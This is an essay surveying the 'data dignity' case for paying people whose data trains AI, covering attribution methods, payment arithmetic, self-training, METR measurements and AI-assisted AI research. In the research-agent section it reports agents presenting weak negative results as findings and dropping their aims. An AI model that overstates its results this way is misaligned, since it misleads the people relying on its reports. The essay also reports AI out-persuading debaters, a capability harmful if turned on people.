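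In their second experiment, Epstein and colleagues described the AI to some participants as a tool used by a human artist, and to others as an AI artist that acted for itself. The reported statistics imply about 320 participants, who rated responsibility and divided $400,000, as an award or a fine, among the artist, the curator, the technologist and the crowd. When the AI appeared as an agent, participants allocated less money to the artist and more to the technologist. The reported test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, which is substantial for a change of wording. The crowd's money did not change significantly (*p* = 0.27), and the crowd came last under both descriptions.

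These results support only part of Lanier and Weyl's case. Describing the software as autonomous shifted money toward its maker, as the two men expected. But participants gave little to the crowd that supplied the data under either description. An experiment of this size would usually detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so the framing might still have a smaller effect on what the crowd receives. The experiment may also understate the framing's effect outside the laboratory, because participants had read that the crowd existed, whereas a buyer who reads a press release may never learn of it.

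*Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) did not repeat the tool-and-agent comparison. Its participants somewhat agreed that people who contribute training data are authors of an AI-generated image, with an average rating of 0.58, about the same as the 0.51 for the users who made the images. Opinions varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.7 for both. The rating for data contributors did not differ significantly between participants who made images and those who judged other people's. The survey asked about authorship, not a share of the money, so it does not contradict the earlier finding that the crowd came last. It does suggest that people will recognise data contributors when asked about them directly.

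### Data as labor

Lanier and Weyl's proposals for payment began as economics. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), including both men, objected to treating data as capital that belongs to whoever collects it, and proposed treating it at least partly as the product of work. People who tag a friend in a photograph, tell a voice assistant to skip a song or review a barbershop give a company something it can learn from. They get a service in return, but no price links it to what they contributed. Users get nothing extra for tagging more carefully, so companies end up with worse data than they could have.

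The absence of payment also has to do with market power. *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl's summary of the paper for the Brookings Institution, describes the large platforms as monopsonists, buyers with so little competition that they can hold down the price they pay. In the standard model, a monopsonist that maximizes profit pays workers a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of what their work adds to revenue, where ε is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the work on offer rises when pay rises by 1%. It pays less than the full value because raising pay to attract one more worker means raising it for all the others too. With ε at 10, workers get about 91% of the value they add. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimate ε at around 0.1 for Amazon Mechanical Turk, which gives about 9%. Real buyers may not use all their power, as the model assumes, but it shows that low pay for data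 need not mean that the data is worth little.

The 2018 paper proposes competition, regulation and "data labor unions" as counterweights. It also raises the possibility of a minimum data wage, while acknowledging that this is an odd idea for work people enjoy. A union could call a strike and certify the quality of its members' data. According to a press article excerpted in Slashdot's *What if People Were Paid For Their Data?* (2018), Weyl also expected unions to negotiate rates, keep reputation scores for members, pass specialist work to them and bill AI firms for what they use. In their 2018 article for Harvard Business Review, Lanier and Weyl called such bodies "mediators of individual data", or MIDs.

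In the Wired essay, the two men write that less than 10% of the American workforce officially works in the technology sector, compared with 30 to 40% in the leading industrial sectors of the 1960s, and they attribute at least part of the gap to the failure to count data as work. But manufacturing as a whole employed only about 30% of American employees in the mid-1960s, so they are comparing one modern sector with nearly all of that era's industry. In a workforce of about 160 million, a gap of 20 percentage points is more than 30 million jobs. Mercor's contractors, who do the kind of data work that companies value most, number in the tens of thousands and average about half an hour a day. Software also employs fewer people than car-making did because each additional car took additional hours on the assembly line, while a trained model can serve another million users without another million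 users' worth of data. Unpaid data may account for some of the gap, but probably not much of it.

### Data dignity, and tracing an answer to its sources

Data dignity extended the proposal beyond wages to include credit. In *There Is No A.I.*, his New Yorker essay, Lanier (2023) describes how a service might trace an output to the people behind it. In his example, which is among the extracts in *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI*, a user requests an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats. A calculation might show that the film would have been different without certain painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers. The service would then name them, and might pay them or their estates. Lanier would at first leave out the billions of people whose writing taught the model grammar. Unions, guilds and professional groups could bring more people in over time, and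 would bargain for them.

In an interview on the podcast StarTalk, Lanier said a language model is like Wikipedia, except that its contributors are less visible and took part less willingly (Boran, 2026, *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*). He also said that problems such as security and hallucination (fluently inventing false statements) become easier to handle once developers look inside the "black box" and find people's work there.

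All of this depends on being able to trace an output to its sources, a problem that machine-learning researchers call training-data attribution. The ideal test is simple to state: train the model again without a given document and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every document would mean training the model billions of times, so researchers estimate the result. A common estimate, the influence function, has this form:

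influence of document *z* on answer *y* ≈ ∇log *p*(*y*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇log *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*y*) and *p*(*z*) are the probabilities that the model gives to the answer and to the document. Each gradient ∇ lists how much a small change in each parameter would raise that probability. If the same changes would make both the document and the answer more likely, the influence is large. *H* describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being able to shift much more freely than others. For a model with a billion parameters, *H* has a billion rows and columns, so every practical method approximates it.

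Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential documents tended to share words with the answer in small models and its theme in larger ones. A small share of the documents carried much of the influence, but the rest was spread over many others. This favors Lanier's plan to begin with a few special contributors over any plan to pay everyone. The estimates were also strangely fragile, since reversing the order of two key phrases in a document could reduce its measured influence to almost nothing.

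The documents that influence a model are often not the ones a reader would credit. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of tracing facts to training text, using a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of text. An old keyword-search method was better at finding passages that stated a fact outright, while the influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to get the fact right. The two sets of passages became more similar as the models grew, but they still differed at the sizes tested. A payment scheme would therefore have to choose which kind of passage to pay for. For example, a historian who established a date may deserve the credit even if a quiz site that repeated it had more influence on the model.

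Exact copying is much easier to find. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that, within seconds, matches long passages in an answer word for word against several trillion tokens of training text. It works for models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. A match shows that the passage was in the training text, but not that the model took it from there.

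Researchers with a model's parameters and training data can therefore rank the likely sources of an output, and can check those estimates by retraining small models. None of these studies yields an exact share for each contributor to a commercial model. Outsiders usually have neither the parameters nor the data, so authors would have to trust the company's calculation of their payment. If payment depended on a score, people would also start to write whatever raised theirs. Behaviour that a model learned by trial and error may have no source document. Tracing may also do less about hallucination than Lanier hopes, because a model may invent a false statement that appears in none of the documents.

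### What the payments could come to

Suppose a laboratory earns $20 billion a year and sets aside 10% of it, or $2 billion, for the people whose work is in its training text. How much each person receives depends almost entirely on the rule for dividing the money. The calculations below use Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens and count a book as 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens.

| Rule for dividing $2 billion | Payment each year |
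|---|---|
| Equal shares for one billion people | $2 per person |
| In proportion to length | $17 per book |
| In proportion to length, with each word in 480,000 published books counting 100 times | about $1,200 per book |
| Equal shares for those 480,000 books and nothing for anyone else | about $4,200 per book |

Data dignity would pay people for each answer they contributed to, which makes the sums smaller still. If the laboratory's models gave a trillion answers a year, the fund could pay a fifth of a cent per answer. Split among ten contributors, that is a fiftieth of a cent each, so a writer would have to contribute to five million answers to earn $1,000. Tracing the contributors would also have to cost well under a fifth of a cent per answer, or it would use up the fund.

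The figure of roughly 480,000 books comes from the best-known payment so far. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 per title before legal fees, and authors often have to share it with their publishers. If the imaginary fund paid in proportion to length, a book would need about 175 years to earn as much from it.

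The settlement is poor evidence of what a book is worth to a model, however. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, had ruled that training on the books was fair use, which American copyright law permits without payment, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic was paying for the way it had obtained the books. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so the company faced a potentially ruinous verdict whatever the books had added to its model. Only titles registered in time with the US Copyright Office qualified, which left out nearly everyone who had written for the web. The authors did well because they had a legal claim they could pursue together, which agrees with Lanier and Weyl's view that people need collective bargaining power to get a price for their data. But the settlement covered past copying and set no continuing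 royalty.

### Would anyone's data be worth much?

The most common objection is that one person's data adds almost nothing. Digitopoly's *Paying for Data* (2019), a blog post by an economist, separates two uses of data. When a platform uses a person's data to choose which advertisements to show her, any payment that comes from the merchant may return to her as a higher price. When a platform uses the data to build a general predictive model, her data is interchangeable with other people's, so its price will be low. The post takes this second point from work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues. They also found that the price may be too low, which is a reason for people to bargain collectively.

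If each additional contributor adds much less value than the last, a general union of internet users would have to enrol almost everybody before it could threaten much of an AI model's value. For example, if a model's value grows with the tenth root of the number of contributors, all equally useful, then ten times as many people make it about 26% more valuable. With a billion contributors, each one adds a ten-billionth of the value, and paying everyone at that rate would distribute a tenth of the total. If half the contributors formed a union and withdrew their data, the model would lose only about 7% of its value, and if 99% withdrew, it would lose about 37%. The tenth root is an arbitrary choice, but any strongly diminishing return gives a similar result.

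Smaller groups whose data has no good substitute would be in a better position to bargain. A group of a few thousand radiologists or speakers of a minor language might do well. Companies already pay high hourly rates for specialist knowledge, which fits this prediction.

Lanier and Weyl's early estimates were far larger. The Good Men Project quotes their 2018 estimate that many Americans could earn $500 to $1,000 a year from their data. They considered this too low because most of the value of data never appears in any accounts, and thought a family of four might eventually make up to $20,000 a year. At $5,000 a person, paying all 340 million Americans would take $1.7 trillion a year, or 85 times the revenue of the laboratory in the example. Christopher Sprigman, a law professor at New York University, told the same publication that he was sceptical of almost every part of the argument and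 saw no sign that the data would prove very valuable. The economist on Digitopoly wrote that people can't expect to earn that much even from writing music, where the right price is still disputed although there have long been clear property rights, collecting agencies and regulators.

Lanier has since lowered his expectations. In the New Yorker essay, he doubts that data dignity could ever grow enough to sustain all of society, in a passage reprinted in *Hidden*, a post on the writer Arnon Grunberg's website. He still prefers it to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone from the state, because he fears that bad actors would try to seize whatever office controlled the payments. He now aims to create "a new creative class instead of a new dependent class". This goal is much more feasible, since a fund that could pay everyone $2 could instead support some thousands of people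 whose work is distinctive.

Credit also has value apart from money. Lanier told UnHerd in 2023 that music streaming went wrong when services such as Spotify promoted the platform and let musicians become anonymous, because anonymous musicians have little power to negotiate. He fears that AI will repeat this on a larger scale. Naming the likely sources of an answer would cost much less than paying them, and current attribution methods are closer to supporting credit than payment.

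### Payment and surveillance

Payment might also increase surveillance. If data earns money, companies have a reason to record more of what people do, and those who most need the money have the strongest reason to allow it. Lanier and Weyl anticipated this objection and replied that bringing data collection into open commerce "is the only alternative to such a culture". In their view, companies will collect data in any case, and the open question is whether people have power over the collection. Workers who earn money can spend it where they like, gain a voice in society and choose to work less, and Lanier and Weyl say this is how working conditions improved in the past.

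The history gives Lanier and Weyl some support, but wages alone did not improve working conditions. Factory workers had wages long before they won an eight-hour day through strikes, unions and laws. Today's data workers are a closer test. The raters in the Guardian's report earned wages but still worked against a timer and had little say over how the company measured them. Payment alone did not give them the power that Lanier and Weyl expect it to bring, though collective bargaining might.

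Instead of requiring companies to pay for data, a legislature can forbid them to collect certain kinds or to keep it for long. The European Union's data protection law already gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many cases. Lanier worked on EU privacy policy for years and came to think such efforts were hopeless, because nobody can define privacy well enough to generalise. But courts apply other concepts that are hard to define exactly, such as negligence, so this does not seem a sufficient reason to give up on privacy law.

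Lanier's usual examples are things people make, such as translations, pictures and posts, but much of what companies collect is a by-product of daily life, including location records, payment histories and mouse movements. People can't withhold this data by stopping work, as a translator can. A person who wants to withhold her location, for example, has to leave her phone at home. For such data, a right to refuse collection and still use the service would probably protect people better than a fee.

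## Whether AI can improve without people

Proposals to pay people for their data assume that AI developers will keep needing it. Lanier and Weyl expected some readers to object that AI was "starting to train itself, without people". They answered that training without human data works only for "a narrow class of problems" that can be defined precisely without statistics or repeated measurement of the world. They gave board games and some problems in science and mathematics as examples, but thought such cases were too rare to tell us much about real-world problems.

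### Learning from a rule instead of examples

The board-game example comes from DeepMind. Its program AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 without seeing a single human game, and AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability *p* for each legal move, along with an estimate *v*, between −1 and 1, of how the game will end. Before each move the program searches ahead, using the network to pick the continuations worth exploring, and records the proportion of its search, *π*, that it spent on each move. These proportions are usually better than the network's first guess because they come from looking ahead. The program plays both sides until the rules settle the result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

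(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty for very large parameters. The squared term pulls the network's forecast toward the actual result, and the sum pulls its first guesses toward the conclusions of the search. A better network makes the next round of searching better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves. It played 4.9 million games against itself, as Carlsmith (2020) notes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Few jobs have either of the two features of games that this method depends on: a program can play as many games as its owner can afford, and the rules always determine the winner correctly.

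A language model has no rules that decide who won a conversation, but some questions do have answers that a program can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason from such questions. DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it problems with instructions to reason first and then state an answer in a fixed format. It did not show the model any worked solutions. The training method, group relative policy optimization, has the model write a group of answers to the same problem. A program gives each answer a reward *r*, chiefly for being correct and partly for keeping to the format. Each answer then receives an advantage:

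A = (r − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems can't be too easy or too hard.

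R1-Zero improved throughout this training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to interrupt itself with phrases such as "wait" and recheck its working. DeepSeek had given it no examples of this, although the pretraining text must contain many people changing their minds in writing. Unlike pretraining, this training adjusted the model using its own answers, which a program had marked as right or wrong.

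People still supplied a good deal. The pretrained model came from human text, and someone had to collect problems with known answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the finished model, describes these problems as coming from unknown sources. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own account, reports that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages, mainly English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, added a reward for keeping to one language, and finished with a round of training on human preferences. The language reward slightly lowered performance. But *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, reports that the readable examples, a small amount of human-designed data, made the model better than R1-Zero at reasoning.

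*Absolute Zero* (2025) went further and used no problem set. One model both writes and solves small programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. When the model proposes a puzzle, a computer runs the code to check that it works, does nothing unsafe and gives the same result every time. The model then tries to solve the puzzle several times. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposal gets a reward of 1 − *s*, or 0 if every attempt fails. A puzzle solved in 2 of 8 attempts gets 0.75, and one solved every time gets 0, so training favors puzzles that are difficult but possible.

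The "zero" in the name refers to training tasks. The procedure starts from a pretrained language model, and people devised the programming language, the software that runs it and the three kinds of puzzle. AlphaZero started with much less, only the rules of the game. Still, once the pretrained model existed, it could get better at this kind of reasoning without anyone writing more examples.

### Model collapse and the supply of checks

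Without a check, training a model on its own output tends to make it worse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text, then trained a successor on text the first had written, and so on. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colors. The researchers named the effect model collapse.

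Part of the cause is sampling. If a phrase appears in a fraction *q* of sentences, the chance that it appears in none of *n* sentences is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When a model writes a million sentences, a phrase that occurs once in a million has about a 37% chance of never appearing. If the phrase is missing, the next model's training data doesn't contain it, and later models are unlikely to bring it back. Rare words, minority views and unusual facts are therefore the first to be lost.

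The experiment discarded the human text after the first generation, which developers have little reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models hold up when each generation adds synthetic text to the original data instead of replacing it. Model collapse is therefore more a risk of careless training than a limit on progress. It also matters less when the model's output can be checked, because the check adds information the model did not have. R1-Zero learned from its own answers without collapsing because a program had thrown out the wrong ones. Self-training works when something other than the model can tell good output from bad, which is roughly the limit Lanier and Weyl described.

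In 2017 the existing rules of Go already provided a check, but somebody has to write most checks for useful work. Developers now buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where an agent can practise filling in a spreadsheet or repairing a program while software scores the result. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Data workers like those described in the last section also write rubrics for tasks that no simple program can score. So reinforcement learning has replaced some human work with other human work. A person who once wrote an example answer now writes a problem and a way of marking it, and the model may try that problem thousands of times.

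It is less clear whether this work could also be automated. *Absolute Zero* automated it for short programs, where running the code shows whether an answer is correct. A model that wrote its own rubric for good legal advice would have no comparable check, so its mistakes about what makes advice good would go into its training.

### How narrow is the class?

A practical version of Lanier and Weyl's test is to ask whether a program could verify a system's success without consulting anyone or waiting to see what happens.

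In mathematics, software can check an AI's work without people. Epoch AI, a research institute, built its FrontierMath benchmark from problems that can take specialists hours or days and whose answers a program can verify. The best models solved under 2% of them when the benchmark came out in November 2024, and scores have risen steeply since. Software can check a proof more strictly if it is written in a formal language such as Lean, because it can examine every step and not only the final answer. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by writing Lean proofs and keeping those the software accepted. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, reaching the silver-medal standard, after people had translated the problems into formal language.

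Lanier and Weyl had allowed for success in "certain scientific and math problems", so none of this contradicts them, though it makes their example look much less modest. They could also argue that a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but cannot determine whether it is worth proving.

Software is harder to classify. The best-known measurements of AI's software ability come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR runs each model on over a hundred software tasks, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026),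 GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every 4.7 months.

The latest estimates are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. In March, METR (2026) also corrected an error in its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success standard is also generous. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, reached 16 hours by that standard but only about 4 hours at 80% success.

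METR's tasks fall within the essay's exception. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks, which makes them less open-ended and leaves less room for value judgments, and none requires working with other agents. Lee makes the same point about benchmarks in general, and adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing or whether someone has done it well.

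Records of real work inside AI companies suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmarks indicate. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. It estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that would still leave a three- or fourfold difference, which presumably reflects the parts of the job that a test cannot check.

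Some software, the code that comes with tests, belongs to the class of problems Lanier and Weyl thought rare, and it makes up a large part of a well-paid occupation. Self-training can work on a problem less tidy than chess as long as the problem comes with a reliable test. On this evidence, Lanier and Weyl were right about this condition but underestimated how many problems would meet it.

### Persuasion, a case with no rulebook

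No program can work out whether an argument has changed someone's mind, because the only way to find out is to ask the person. Persuasion is therefore a fair test of what AI can do outside the exception. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations, run by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

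Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such people moved it by 7.2. Fifty-six competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them for about eight hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders. In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

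Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the reason. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and came almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it for another eight hours fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to +1.6). The AI won by supplying more information in the same conversation, and its individual messages seem to have been about as persuasive as a champion's. The debates were in text, so the debaters could not use their voices or faces.

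The result does not contradict Lanier and Weyl's statement about training without human data, because these models had learned from human writing and human ratings, and the experimenters gave them a strategy that earlier research had found to work best. But it does count against an inference many readers would draw from the essay, that a system which depends on human data cannot do better than the people who supplied it. The AI's information came from people, but no single person could produce it at that speed.

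### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems could do the research that produces their successors, their ability to improve without people would no longer depend on finding the right kind of problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how close AI systems are to doing that research.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents accounted for about three-quarters of the combined total, though an hour of an agent's running time is hardly equivalent to an hour of a researcher's attention. The median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day at public prices. OpenAI also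 reported that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of work, for which Anthropic let METR use internal data and interview staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), its main estimate is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Growth in computing power did not explain the change.

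*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may therefore overstate the real gain. Much of the gain may have come on the kind of problems where Lanier and Weyl thought progress was possible.

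Staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model put themselves at around 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. If AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

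1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half the work of research went 12 times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. Even if that half took no time, the overall speed would only double. The one-half share is an assumption, but the calculation shows why the parts of research that AI handles worst matter so much. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

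Anthropic staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were still a small part of the work, though METR saw signs that these contributions would soon grow. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR had found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

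*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when left alone with a research question. Earlier tests mostly asked agents to improve a number that a program could compute. In others, researchers submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where peer review is an unreliable measure of quality. NeurIPS once had two committees review the same papers and found that about half of the accepted ones would have been rejected in a second round. Kirgis and colleagues instead took the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and had the original authors grade the results. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the open web.

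The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible directions, much like those the authors had taken, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. Both finished with more than half the money unspent. Across dozens of rounds of revision, the AI reviewers the agents consulted never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

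The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already settled on their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and saw much the same failures, so the result was not limited to one model. Companies have since released stronger models, which might give different results on the same test. In these experiments, the AI mostly failed at judging what would settle a question and when to start again, and no checker tests that part of research.

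Research problems can be hard for AI agents even when the results can be checked precisely. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of effort for each further 1% of speed. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. The two best gained about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models made no real gains. The contest's maintainer thought most of the ideas were usable but many were unoriginal. A precise measure of success lets a system practise, but it doesn't guarantee that practice will produce new ideas.

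### Does one mind out-compute every computer?

Lanier and Weyl also argued that people would remain indispensable for a separate reason. They wrote that estimates suggest a single human mind has more computational capacity than all the world's computers combined. They thought this was unlikely to change soon because Moore's law (the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) was slowing.

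Carlsmith wrote his report later in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. His methods included estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail, and scaling up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not to be enough, found a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed at less than 10%.

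The fastest supercomputer of 2020, Fugaku in Japan, could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. For a recent AI cluster, take xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had about 200,000 Nvidia chips in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that neural networks use, so the cluster manages 200,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁰. Dividing by each estimate for the brain gives the number of brains that each machine could match:

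| Operations a second for one brain | Fugaku, 2020 | 200,000-chip cluster, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of the plausible range) | 40,000 | 20 million |
| 10¹⁵ (probably enough) | 400 | 200,000 |
| 10¹⁷ (high end of the plausible range) | 4 | 2,000 |
| 10²¹ (under 10% chance that more is needed) | 0.0004 | 0.2 |

In 2020, when the essay was published, one machine had as much computing power as four brains, even at the high end of Carlsmith's plausible range. The world's computers together had far more. Three billion smartphones, at a modest 10¹¹ operations a second each, come to 3 × 10²⁰, which is 300,000 times what Carlsmith thought was probably enough for a brain. The essay's claim was therefore very likely wrong at the time. Its prediction also failed, because companies got around the slowing of Moore's law by buying many more chips.

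It could still be right. Carlsmith stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and he estimated how much computation would be enough to do the brain's tasks, not how much it would take to reproduce everything that happens in the brain. Someone who counted every molecular event as computation would get a much larger number for the brain, but would then have to count the molecular events in the chips too.

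None of this shows that a large enough computer will think. A machine also needs memory, fast internal connections and above all the right software, which may be very hard to create. Carlsmith cites Lanier, among others, for this objection. Lanier made it in his 2000 manifesto against people who expected faster hardware to bring intelligence by itself. The objection was good, and it applies equally to the 2020 argument. If ample computing power doesn't show that machines will replace people, it would have been odd to rest that argument on a shortage of it.

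### Three kinds of dependence

"AI depends on people" can mean that developers trained it on human data, that human data limits what it can do, or that it needs people to keep contributing. Lanier and Weyl move between these meanings, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

Today's leading systems learned from human data. Every large language model, including R1-Zero and the model in *Absolute Zero*, starts with pretraining on text that people wrote. AlphaZero did not learn from human data, but nobody has built a general system that way. The human origin of these systems' abilities supports the contributors' claim to credit.

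The evidence so far is mostly against the idea that human data sets an upper limit on AI. When a program can check the answers, models improve on what they learned from text through trial and error, much as AlphaGo Zero surpassed the Go players of its day. No program can check persuasion, but in the persuasion experiments AI systems still beat champions through quantity and speed. There may still be other limits. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were trained on far more research than any scientist has read, but they could not produce a publishable paper in six days. It is hard to say whether they failed because they lacked human data on how to judge research or because of a weakness that better training will fix.

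The essay's forecast depends most on whether AI will keep needing human input, since the replacement of people is a mirage only if that need lasts. AI does need people today. They write the checks and many of the tasks, choose which problems deserve attention, and step in when agents go wrong, as they did in more than half of OpenAI's longer successful tasks. Models also need outside sources for new facts, because they can't learn who won yesterday's election through self-play, but cameras, instruments and public records can supply much of this information without anyone meaning to contribute.

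Even if AI always needs some of this help, the amount it needs has been falling. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they were running for three times as many. A company could still need people to set goals and judge results, but far fewer of them. The essay gives no reason why the number must stay high.

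## Replacing people or augmenting them

A system that needs only a few people to run it could still leave everyone else better off, if it helps them do more or gives them new kinds of work. Lanier and Weyl want developers to build technology that augments people in this way, instead of technology that does people's tasks without them. To follow this advice, developers and investors need to be able to tell the two apart, preferably before building starts.

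### Human parity as the wrong target

The field usually measures progress by human parity, the point at which a system does a task as well as a person. Siddarth and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is the worst level to aim for, using an analogy with the "uncanny valley" in animation. Viewers like an animated figure more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human and they suddenly find it unpleasant. They like it again only when the likeness is nearly perfect. Siddarth and colleagues argue that the economic value of improving a machine dips in the same way. A machine far below human level replaces nobody, and one far above it has no human competitors left, so improvements at either end are useful. Near human level, employers replace workers with machines that are hardly any better.

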